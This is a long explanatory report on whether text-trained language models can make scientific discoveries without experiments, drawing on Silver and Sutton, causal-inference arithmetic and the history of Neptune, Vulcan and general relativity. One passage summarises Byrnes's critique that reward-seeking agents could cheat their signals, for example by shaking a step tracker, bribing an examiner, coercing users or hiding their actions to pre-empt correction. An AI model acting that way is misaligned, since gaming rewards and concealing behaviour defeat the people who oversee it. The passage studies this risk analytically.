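# Does discovery need experiments? Language models trained on text and the role of feedback from the world

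## The question and the four sources of evidence a machine can learn from

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting the next word in a vast amount of human writing, including much of the world's published science. No researcher can read more than a small fraction of the literature, and a finding in a kidney journal may explain a puzzle in a skin journal even if no one has read both. A model trained on both should be well placed to make the connection. Yet for several years after ChatGPT came out in 2022, scientists credited language models with almost no discoveries, and researchers still disagree about why.

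In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked the question in the form people still repeat. He said that the models had memorized more or less all of human knowledge but had not been able to "make a single new connection that has led to a discovery". A moderately intelligent person who knew that much, he argued, would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure. Amodei, whose company makes Claude, conceded that he didn't really have an answer. He guessed that knowing a great many facts matters in biology, and that the models knew the facts but were not quite skilled enough to put them together. In February 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* reported that Patel had still heard no good answer.

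The premise has weakened since then. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed public records in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) and found reports of software vulnerabilities rising sharply in 2026 and solutions to open mathematical problems rising somewhat, with AI contributing to both. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof about the equations of fluid flow. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude's help to find and release a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859.

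The uneven progress is still a puzzle. METR also followed seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency, including the strength of the chess engine Stockfish and the time it takes to train a small language model, and saw no clear change of pace in any of them. These results fit poorly with the simplest explanation, that models make discoveries wherever a computer can score their attempts, because a computer can score a chess engine well. Other possible explanations METR lists are how much people spend on running models in each field, how much AI companies keep secret, and how good the records are. AI agents gathered the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

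### How a language model learns

Training begins with a fixed collection of text, which developers cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token and computes a penalty, −log *p*, called the loss. The loss is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss, and repeats this across the whole collection.

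Amodei argued for the method to Patel by saying that good prediction demands a lot of a model. To continue "two plus two equals", it needs some arithmetic. To continue a story in which Chuck takes an object away while Mary is out of the room, it needs some idea of what Mary believes. He also described how the method might fail. In high-level programming the most important tokens are rare, so a loss summed over all tokens could reward the look of good code over its substance. He did not expect that to happen, but the worry also applies to science, where a decisive sentence may sit among a million routine ones.

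Next-word prediction supplies a feedback signal, meaning a result that shows how good a guess was. But this signal only shows how well the guess matches the text. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and a model trained on their writing would have lowered its loss by predicting that explanation.

Developers follow this stage with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model writes whole answers, each answer gets a score, and the program adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The source of the score matters a great deal. In early chatbots, the scores came largely from people, who were paid raters or customers. Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, argues that this is why those models could answer questions up to the limits of human expertise but rarely beyond. In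 roughly the eighteen months before he wrote, developers had turned to scores that a machine can verify, such as whether a program passes its tests, and the number of announced discoveries grew over the same period.

The timing fits, though models also grew larger and companies spent more on them over the same months. METR offers the same explanation, but its support is less independent than it seems, since its own site names Cunningham as one of the two people behind its survey. His description of the newer models as trained "against the real world" is also broad. A software test does give real feedback, but only about the software, not about livers or alloys.

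The last source of evidence comes after training, when developers connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a program that runs code, a simulator, or sometimes laboratory equipment. The model writes a command, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model uses to compute its next words. A tool-connected agent repeats this cycle many times on one task.

### Weights and context

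A result used in training changes the model's weights, and the change stays for every later user and question. A result that arrives while the model is in use normally only lengthens the context, the text the model is working from at that moment. An agent that sees a failed test may write better code a minute later, but its weights are the same at the end of the session as at the start.

Patel came to see this as the real obstacle. TBPN Digest (2025) summarises his comparison, in which a child tries to play a piece on the saxophone, fails, and leaves written notes for the next child, who is just as new to the instrument, and none of the children becomes a musician. In his own podcast work, models were about five out of ten at rewriting a transcript or picking out a promising clip, and he had no way to coach them past that.

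The comparison suits a manual skill better than a theory. Scientists pass on much of what they know in notes, and anyone who reads that a hypothesis failed can rule it out. Cunningham's examples of systems that have made discoveries include Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which leaves the weights of its language models fixed and keeps an archive of the best-scoring programs, from which the models propose the next changes. They also include TTT-Discover, which keeps training its weights while it works on a single problem. The developers of both systems report new records in mathematics and computing, so lasting changes to the weights don't seem strictly necessary, at least where a computer can score the results. Whether notes are enough for laboratory work is a harder question, and the example of podcast editing doesn't settle it.

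### Text, measurements, automatic checks and experiments

Most of a model's first training consists of recorded text, including journals, textbooks, patents and web pages. Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, cite an index of some 170 million publications going back to the seventeenth century. They estimate that open access and publishers' public deals with AI companies make a little under half of them available for training. Unlicensed copies on the internet would raise that share by an unknown amount. So Patel probably overstated how much a model has memorized when he described it as having memorized everything.

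Recorded measurements are data from instruments, such as gene sequences, telescope readings or the positions of atoms in a protein. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out.

In an automatic check, a computer applies fixed rules to an attempt and returns a verdict. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, got such a verdict from the rules of the game at the end of every match. Mathematicians can write a proof as code in a language called Lean. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small core program called the kernel then uses basic logical axioms to check that no step has a gap. The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*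 (2026) certified it a day after its release. The communities ran several independent checkers, some written in different programming languages, so that a bug in one would be unlikely to let an error past all of them. They also compared the statement at the top of the proof with the standard definition of the hypothesis, since a checker confirms only that the code proves the statement as written.

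Medicine and materials science have nothing like this, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* points out. No software can certify that a drug works, so somebody has to run a physical experiment. Research on ulcers shows what an experiment can add. In the early 1980s the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found a spiral bacterium in the stomachs of most of their patients with ulcers. They could not tell from their tissue samples whether the bacterium caused the damage or merely thrived in damaged tissue. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it, and his stomach became inflamed. He was only one person and did not develop an ulcer, so trials of antibiotics were still needed. But he now had evidence that the bacterium could cause inflammation, which he could not have got by rereading the samples.

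The tissue samples were a passive record because Marshall and Warren took patients as they came and changed nothing. Drinking the culture was an active experiment, an observation that the learner chose to make, usually by changing something and watching the result. Data is passive when the learner had no say over what anyone tried. The protein structures AlphaFold learned from came from thousands of careful experiments, but for AlphaFold they were still a passive record. A program that picks its own moves in a simulated game is experimenting, even though nothing physical happens. A learner that can choose its observations can go straight to the case on which two theories disagree, which a passive record includes only if somebody else happened to look there.

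Passive records can still be useful, but how far they can take a learner depends on the subject. Cunningham explains this in terms of dimensions. If an outcome depends on a great many separate factors, nothing can replace collecting data on them. If a few underlying regularities govern it, a learner can get a long way by thinking harder about the data it already has. He believes that many fields that seemed to depend on a great many factors have turned out to be governed by a few regularities.

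### What counts as a discovery

In this report, a discovery is a result that is new, true, and checked by someone other than its proposer. METR uses a looser definition that covers any advance in public knowledge, including more efficient algorithms. Neither definition requires the result to be important, so both count minor results as discoveries. For example, METR's figures include 15 vulnerabilities that were found in the data-transfer program cURL in the first half of 2026 and marked as involving AI, and 12 of them are rated "Low" severity.

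Adding importance to the definition would make agreement even harder. *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the American policy institute RAND, argues that producing a correct new result is not especially difficult, because anyone can chain a few known facts together into one that nobody has written down. It is harder to produce a result that other researchers find interesting, which they judge partly by beauty and fashion. The commentary also separates computational discoveries, such as AlphaFold's, from conceptual ones, such as Darwin's natural selection, an idea that people can grasp once they hear it and then build on. Its author had found no conceptual discovery from a language model. He also expected disputes over credit, since researchers pass ideas back and forth with chatbots and afterwards cannot easily tell who contributed what.

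That commentary, from June 2025, expressed doubt that any indisputable breakthrough was near, but correctly picked pure mathematics as the likeliest place for one. Whether the Riemann proof is correct is nearly settled, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his confidence at 98 or 99 per cent. Other arguments about it continue. Levent Alpöge, who released the proof, says that he chose the approach and that Claude then "far outpaced me", and he admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. The proof does not yet meet RAND's test for a conceptual discovery. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that on 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

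According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a Cambridge-led team reported in October that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not match the written paper, although the team's leader thinks the code does contain a valid solution. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours among mathematicians about where the proof had come from, which OpenAI denied.

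Some sceptics doubt that a model's output can be called "new". *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) argues that models get better at reasoning puzzles because people have written more about those puzzles, and that the intelligence belongs to the humans. This may well be right about famous brain-teasers, but it is much harder to defend for a theorem that nobody had proved, even if every ingredient of the proof came from human mathematics.

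Explanations of the models' slow start, and of their patchy progress since, come down to four positions:

- Discovery requires interaction with the world, because a learner that only studies what people have written cannot get far beyond them until its own attempts start to produce results that correct it.
- Reasoning over existing evidence can be enough, because published facts and data already imply many conclusions that nobody has drawn, and a capable enough model can draw them without a new experiment.
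- The scientific record leaves out what a model would need, above all the failed attempts and the unwritten know-how of working laboratories, so that even flawless reasoning would start from a partial account.
- Feedback alone is not enough, because a system that only raises its score on a goal somebody else has set will not find the questions nobody thought to ask, and for those it needs a search with no fixed end.

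## The case that discovery requires interaction with the world

David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) make the best-known argument that a machine must act in the world to make discoveries. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI built on human writing is approaching its limit, and that the next advances will come from agents that learn from the results of their own actions. Sutton invented several basic methods of reinforcement learning, and Silver, his former student, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo.

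### A ceiling on what people can teach

Silver and Sutton argue that a machine can become competent at many tasks by imitating people, but probably cannot exceed human ability on many of the important ones. One reason is that developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality text that could still improve a strong model. Another is that new theorems and technologies are, by definition, missing from existing text. Synthetic data generated by a fixed method won't help for long, because a strong model soon learns everything the method can teach it. They want data that improves as the learner improves, which an agent can generate through its own attempts. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by trying out steps in a formal proof system.

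A model can't copy a new discovery from its training data, but it may still be able to work one out from that data. No existing text contains an undiscovered theorem, for example, yet a theorem first proved next year may follow from axioms that fit on a page of an old textbook.

Silver and Sutton's stronger point, which Cunningham also makes, is that an agent that learns only from human prejudgements usually hits a ceiling, because it cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. A human prejudgement is a mark that an expert gives a model's answer before anyone has acted on it. A grounded reward comes from the environment after the agent has acted, such as a measured level of carbon dioxide, an exam result or the tensile strength of a new material. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it tasted good. A chef who reads the recipe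 and predicts a good cake is prejudging.

For example, suppose that in 1980 a developer had trained a medical model on marks from stomach specialists. If the model had occasionally suggested antibiotics for an ulcer, the specialists would probably have marked the suggestion down, and training would have made it rarer. Better training would only have matched the model more closely to the specialists' mistake. If the developer had instead scored each suggestion by whether the patient's ulcer came back within a year, antibiotics would have done well, but each score would have required treating a patient and waiting a year.

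A model trained on human marks can still outdo the people who mark it, because people can recognise many things that they can't produce. A mathematician can check a proof that she would never have found. Human marks hold a model back most in fields where the experts are confident and wrong, or where nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one by looking at it, as in much of medicine and materials science.

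Silver and Sutton argue that reasoning alone won't take a language model past the mistakes of the people it learned from. They accept that a model that writes out its working can in principle carry out any computation, but they object that it still starts from premises people supplied. They imagine agents trained on the thought of earlier periods. An agent from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things. An agent from 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, one from 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics, and one from 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. They argue that people got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without that contact with reality, they write, an agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

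The thought experiment is persuasive about animism, since nobody could get the laws of motion by rereading myths, but it is less persuasive about later periods, when the written record contained measurements as well as opinions. Newton worked out his theory of gravity largely from other people's observations of planets, moons and comets, which nobody could move. A model trained on the physics of 1890 would have learned Newton's theory, and also that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than the theory predicts. It would have had a fact that contradicted the dominant theory, though whether it could have got from there to Einstein's explanation is an open question. Silver and Sutton use "interaction" both for collecting new measurements and for changing something to see what happens, and astronomers made a lot of progress with measurements alone.

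Grounded rewards also carry risks, which Silver and Sutton acknowledge. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer chances to step in, and an agent that stops reasoning in human terms is harder to interpret. They suggest an adaptive reward, based on measured signals such as heart rate or exam results, with the user's satisfaction gradually changing which signals count. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this would fail because an agent can cheat on any of the signals. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker can attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for a Spanish exam result can bribe the examiner. A powerful agent could also raise the user's satisfaction by force. Byrnes expects developers to keep catching such tricks and correcting the reward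 until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. That forecast concerns agents far more capable than those of 2025, and Byrnes thinks that a safe reward probably exists, although nobody has found it. Simpler forms of cheating could affect any automated laboratory, because an agent rewarded for a reading of an alloy's strength gains as much from an instrument that reads too high as from a stronger alloy.

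### What supporters of the argument have said since

Sutton went further in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel that September. He said language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. A learner with a real model of the world, as he uses the term, makes a prediction, sees the result and changes if the result surprises it. Patel objected that next-word prediction works the same way, because the model guesses and then updates. Sutton replied that the next word is only what the model ought to say, not what the world does in response to an action.

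Sutton has a point about a finished model, whose weights stay the same whatever happens to it. His point is weaker for training. Suppose the text reads "we cooled the sample to 90 kelvin and its resistance", and the model has to predict the next word. The right word depends on how the resistance changed, so training corrects the model with a fact about the world, even though a person wrote it down.

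Sutton treats mathematics as a special case. He told Patel that working out the consequences of assumptions is computation and that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but that people and machines have to learn how the empirical world behaves. AI-assisted proofs are therefore weak evidence against his position. But this position is narrower than the one in his chapter with Silver, which lists mathematics alongside coding and science as a field where human data is running out and presents AlphaProof as an early success of learning from experience.

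By 2026, Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with another former student, Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia podcast interview from that year, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning should work together, but that researchers who love human knowledge have tended to neglect learning. Javed had no objection to any amount of pre-training, but both object to developers freezing the weights afterward. Just switching learning back on doesn't work, because a model that updates on one new example at a time tends to damage what it already knows, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says this problem can be solved. He plans to give each weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change, and to keep adding random units that training can develop or discard. He hopes to put these pieces together over the next couple of years.

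The 2025 chapter had a looser standard. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton count any adaptation to feedback as reinforcement learning, even if it happens only in the model's context. A tool-connected agent that reads an error message and fixes its program is learning from experience by that definition, but not by the one Sutton and Javed now use, because its weights never change.

Sutton and Javed also reject simulators that people build. Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake". He argued that the world contains other minds, worn motors and endless other details, so any program that imitates it will be tiny by comparison. The interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with the road and correcting it, so the people were the ones learning from the world. He would prefer that agents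 build and correct their own simulators. Silver and Sutton are less strict in their chapter, which lists a materials simulator among the possible sources of grounded reward.

Silver, a former student of Sutton's, now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed investment so far (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe its goal as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. They work for one of its investors, so their description is partly salesmanship, but the programme is stricter than Oak Lab's and also stricter than AlphaProof's, which began with human proofs. A system that started from nothing would have to rediscover the contents of a school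 textbook before reaching anything new. Three of the six people Silver hired had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that mastered the video game StarCraft II. If Ineffable trains its agents in game-like worlds, Sutton's objection to human-made simulators applies to its approach.

Other critics of training on text alone want different remedies. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued the sceptical side in a discussion with DeepMind's Adam Brown, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed a machine that would learn how the world works mostly by watching it, then use that knowledge to plan. Trial and error plays a small part in his design, and a machine could learn a great deal from a large passive record if that record were video instead of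 text. Periodic Labs, founded in 2025 by former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, is building automated laboratories so that AI models can learn from physical experiments.

### What a learner gains by choosing

Two small calculations make the case for experiments more precise. The first uses Marshall and Warren's problem of whether the bacterium or the inflammation came first. Suppose that a survey of 100 people had given these invented figures:

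| | Stomach inflamed | Stomach healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium present | 40 | 10 |
| Bacterium absent | 10 | 40 |

The bacterium may cause inflammation. If half of all people carry it, and inflammation develops in 80 per cent of carriers and, for other reasons, in 20 per cent of everyone else, the result is exactly this table. Or inflammation may come first and let the bacterium in. If half of all people have inflamed stomachs, and the bacterium settles in 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of healthy ones, the result is the same table. A survey of a million people would produce the same proportions, so it would not help the researchers choose between the explanations.

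An experiment can separate them. Researchers could pick people at random, give them the bacterium and count the inflamed stomachs. Write X = 1 for "bacterium present", Y = 1 for "stomach inflamed", and do(X = 1) for the act of giving someone the bacterium, whatever X would have been otherwise. Then:

- If the bacterium causes inflammation, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8.
- If inflammation lets the bacterium in, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5, because adding bacteria does not change whether a stomach is inflamed.

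Finding inflamed stomachs in 16 of 20 volunteers would be about 47 times more likely if the bacterium were the cause than if it were not. Marshall had only one volunteer, himself, but his case was stronger evidence than a random one because he knew his stomach had been healthy beforehand.

It also matters which thing the researchers change. Some hidden factor, such as diet, might make people prone to both the bacterium and the inflammation. This could produce the same table, and giving people the bacterium would again leave the rate of inflammation at 50 per cent. To tell whether there is a hidden factor or the inflammation comes first, the researchers would have to change something else, for example by healing the inflammation to see whether the bacterium disappears.

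Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal reasoning, sorts questions about causes into three levels: what goes with what, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if things had gone differently. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level almost never settle questions on the level above without added assumptions. Sometimes good assumptions are available. If a gene makes people more likely to catch the bacterium, and people with the gene also have more inflammation, then the bacterium is probably the cause, provided that the gene affects the stomach in no other way. Epidemiologists often rely on such natural experiments because they can't ethically run real ones.

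In other problems, a passive record would eventually give the answer, but a learner who chooses what to test needs far fewer observations. Suppose a material changes state at an unknown point on a temperature scale from 0 to 1, and each test shows only whether a sample is above or below that threshold. A learner who chooses the temperatures can start at 0.5, find out which half contains the threshold, test the middle of that half, and so on. After *n* tests, the remaining interval has a width of 1/2ⁿ, which is just under 0.001 after ten tests.

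A learner who receives tests done at random temperatures has to wait until two of them happen to fall close to the threshold, one on each side. After *n* random tests, the gap between the nearest tests on either side averages about 2/*n*. Finding the threshold to within a millionth therefore takes about two million random tests, but only 20 if the learner chooses the temperatures.

The size of this advantage depends on the problem. Halving works because temperatures come in order, so one test rules out every temperature on one side. If exactly one of 1,000 compounds works, and testing one gives no hint about the others, a learner who chooses which compounds to test can do little more than avoid repeats. That learner needs about 500 tests on average, compared with 1,000 for a learner who receives compounds at random with repeats.

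Choosing one test at a time is also slow, because each test has to wait for the result of the last. Silver and Sutton themselves point out that drug trials can't happen overnight, and they think this may limit how fast AI improves itself. If a test takes a month, a laboratory might prefer to test 31 samples at evenly spaced temperatures, then 31 more within the interval that contains the threshold. This reaches the same precision in two months instead of ten.

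### Experiments that other people have run

In both calculations, the passive learner has only the observations that happen to reach it. A language model is better placed because its training text contains many accounts of experiments. Once Marshall had published his result, a model could learn it from the paper. Bareinboim's theorem limits what anyone can conclude from observation without intervention, but much of the medical literature consists of trials, in which researchers did intervene.

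Patel made a version of this reply to Sutton. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes many steps that nobody could work out by reasoning alone, from making the bait to processing the meat safely. Generations of hunters found these steps by something like trial and error, and young hunters learn them by imitating their elders. Sutton agreed with this account but called imitation a small addition to the basic learning that people share with other animals. Science depends heavily on imitation, whatever its share in animal learning. Chemists, for example, use the periodic table without first repeating the experiments behind it.

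So a text-trained model can learn causes and effects that other people have already tested. But a discovery has to be new, and in the experimental sciences the decisive test is often one that nobody has run. Before 1984, Marshall could not have looked up what happens when a healthy person swallows a culture of the bacterium. Somebody who reads that the threshold lies between 0.412 and 0.413 needs another measurement to narrow it further. The limit on learning from text shown by the two calculations therefore applies wherever nobody has done the experiment, which is the case for much of the frontier in biology and materials science but almost none of pure mathematics.

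Even there, a reader can sometimes combine the results of several experiments to answer a question that nobody has tested. Suppose a drug lowers a certain protein in 90 per cent of patients, while the protein falls in only 20 per cent of patients without it. Suppose other researchers lowered the protein by a different method and saw 70 per cent of patients recover when it was low and 10 per cent when it was high. Then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 64 per cent, of patients should recover with the drug, and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 22 per cent, without it. This prediction holds only if the drug affects recovery solely through the protein and the patients in the trials were alike. Drugs often have unexpected effects, so someone would still have to test whether patients recover with the drug before doctors could rely on the answer.

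The machine that makes a prediction doesn't have to be the one that tests it. Javed told Sequoia's interviewers that a machine would have to find a new paradigm through its own experience, but neither calculation supports a claim that strong. A model could write a list of predictions and leave laboratories to test them, as theoretical physicists leave most experiments to their colleagues. How well this works depends on how often the predictions are right. If one in three is right, a laboratory can work down the list, but if one in 10,000 is right, the model needs to see the results as they come in so it can use each failure to choose what to try next.

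## The case that reasoning over existing evidence can be enough

A model whose predictions were usually right would need few experiments, and scientists have made some successful predictions from evidence already in print. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet should be, and an astronomer found Neptune there the night he received Le Verrier's letter. Albert Einstein developed a new theory of gravity starting from a fact Galileo knew, that objects of different weights fall at the same rate in the absence of air resistance. Paul Dirac wrote an equation for the electron whose extra solutions turned out to describe the positron, a particle nobody had yet identified.

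People who think reasoning can be enough conclude from these cases that existing evidence already rules out far more theories than anyone has checked against it. Checking takes skilled thought, which has always been scarce. On this view, experiments may seem indispensable partly because people think slowly and often find it quicker to run a test than to work out what the evidence already implies. A machine that reasoned better would learn more from the same evidence before it needed new data. People who hold this view can still accept that many questions need experiments.

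### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, gave a bold version of this view in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. The story is set on an Earth where people are slightly cleverer than we are. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, either brighter or dimmer. After seven weeks, the flickers have produced 4,194,304 binary digits, which form a picture of another universe. A new picture arrives every ten years. After the third, physicists make a big correction to their guess at that universe's laws of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

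Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a small fraction of the information his senses gave him. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

The claim rests on an ideal method called Solomonoff induction. It gives every possible theory a starting probability, which halves with each extra binary digit needed to write the theory down. Each binary digit of evidence can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. A theory that takes 10,000 digits to state could therefore, in principle, become a serious candidate after about 10,000 digits of perfectly chosen evidence. For comparison, one uncompressed frame from a cheap webcam contains over seven million binary digits.

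Yudkowsky himself notes that a digit gives no information about a quantity it doesn't correlate with. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple* (2023) that this defeats the claim. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but in ten seconds the attraction would move each by only about a billionth of a metre, which a breath of wind would hide. (titotal's figure is ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. More footage wouldn't help much, because after twenty frames of a falling apple, another frame adds almost no new information.

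The footage also fits many other explanations. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, and a reasoner who prefers simple theories should find that hard to accept.

Commenters replied that Newton's law is an approximation to general relativity, so evidence for one is usually evidence for the other, and that Einstein's equations are short when written as mathematics. titotal answered that anyone programming a falling apple would use neither theory, since a constant downward pull is enough. The two sides were measuring simplicity differently, and neither settled which measure a superintelligence should use.

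titotal seems right that three frames could not give anyone good reason to believe general relativity. Yet one of his rival explanations, the accelerating spaceship, is very nearly the idea that set Einstein on the road to it. A reasoner can think of the right theory long before any evidence singles it out. A language model is also far better supplied than the machine with the webcam, since its training text includes Cavendish's result and centuries of astronomy. The history of physics is therefore a fairer test of the view than the apple.

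### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed about a thirtieth of a degree from the path astronomers expected, even allowing for the pull of the other known planets. Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. He guessed the planet's distance from a rule of thumb about how planets are spaced, then calculated the mass and position that would best account for the drift. In September 1846 he sent the position to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory, and Galle found Neptune within a degree of it. John Couch Adams had made a similar calculation in England.

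Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The long axis of Mercury's oval orbit slowly rotates, by 574 arcseconds a century by modern figures (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for 531 of these, which leaves 43. In 1859 Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38 and again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, Le Verrier believed him, and astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan. They searched for it for decades, often during eclipses, and several reported seeing it, but Vulcan doesn't exist and no sighting held up.

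Other astronomers had faced similar puzzles and tried other remedies:

| Puzzle | Proposal | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon's orbit swings round twice as fast as theory gives | Alexis Clairaut, 1747: Newton's law needs an extra term | Clairaut redid his sums in 1749 and found that a crude approximation had caused the gap |
| Uranus strays from its path | Le Verrier, 1846: an unseen planet | Galle saw Neptune |
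| Mercury's orbit swings round too fast | Le Verrier, 1859: an unseen planet | Searches failed, and in 1915 general relativity supplied the missing 43 arcseconds |
| The same | Asaph Hall, 1894: gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016, and not exactly 2 | Later work on the Moon's motion ruled it out |

Clairaut's case supports the view that reasoning can be enough, because he solved the puzzle by thinking harder about the data he had. Le Verrier's two cases show the limits of reasoning alone. He used the same law and the same kind of calculation both times, and his success with Neptune made Vulcan look more likely. A model that had read everything published by 1859 would have had good reason to expect Vulcan to exist. Astronomers had to look through telescopes to tell which planet was real, but they did not have to run an experiment.

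### General relativity, 1907 to 1915

Newton's theory uses mass in two ways. A body's inertial mass, *m*ᵢ, measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass, *m*g, measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body therefore accelerates at (*m*g/*m*ᵢ) × *g*, where *g* is the strength of gravity. All bodies fall at the same rate only if the two masses are always equal. Experiments had shown that they are, and Loránd Eötvös eventually confirmed it to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory doesn't explain why they are equal. It also treats gravity as acting instantly across any distance, which conflicts with Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity, in which no influence travels faster than light.

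In 1907, while writing a review article on relativity, Einstein realized that a person falling freely from a roof would feel no gravity. He then imagined a physicist in a closed box that a steady force pulls through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate. Under Einstein's equivalence principle, nothing the physicist does inside can distinguish this box from one standing on Earth, so the equality of inertial and gravitational mass needs no further explanation.

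The principle has consequences that nobody had observed. In the accelerating box, a beam of light that enters on one side hits the other side slightly lower down, because the box has risen while the light crossed. So light must also bend in a box standing on Earth. If that box is three metres wide, light crosses it in a hundred-millionth of a second and drops by ½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² metres, which is less than a third of the width of a proton and too small for any experiment of Einstein's time to detect.

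Einstein's reasoning also produced wrong answers. In 1911 he calculated how much starlight should bend as it passes the Sun and got about half the value his finished theory gives. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich took an expedition to Crimea to measure the bending during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned him. A good measurement would have shown Einstein that his 1911 value was wrong.

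By 1912 Einstein had realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had begun to develop in the 1850s, and he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that they came very close to the right equations in 1913 but dropped them because Grossmann concluded that they did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. The equations were sound, but the two men had made a wrong assumption about unchanging gravitational fields, so they published wrong equations instead. When Einstein and another friend, Michele Besso, applied these to Mercury, they got 18 arcseconds a century instead of 43.

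Einstein kept the wrong theory for two more years. By the summer of 1915, he knew that it failed for Mercury and for rotating objects, and that his argument for its being the only possible theory was flawed. In November he sent the Prussian Academy a new paper every week for four weeks, knowing that the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem. The third paper explained Mercury's orbit and the fourth contained the final equations. According to the theory, an orbit swings round on each circuit by

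6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)) radians,

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* the orbit's average radius and *e* a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury, this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43. Astronomers had measured every quantity in the formula beforehand, so Einstein had nothing to adjust, whereas Le Verrier had been free to choose Vulcan's mass and distance to fit.

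General relativity is probably the best case for reasoning from the record. Almost everything Einstein used was in print by 1907, and a reasoner who had avoided Grossmann's mistake might have finished two years sooner. But Einstein did have feedback from the world. Astronomers had published the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit in the 1800s, and this measurement counted against his 1913 theory and supported his 1915 theory. An old measurement can correct a new idea just as a fresh one can, provided the reasoner didn't use it to build the idea.

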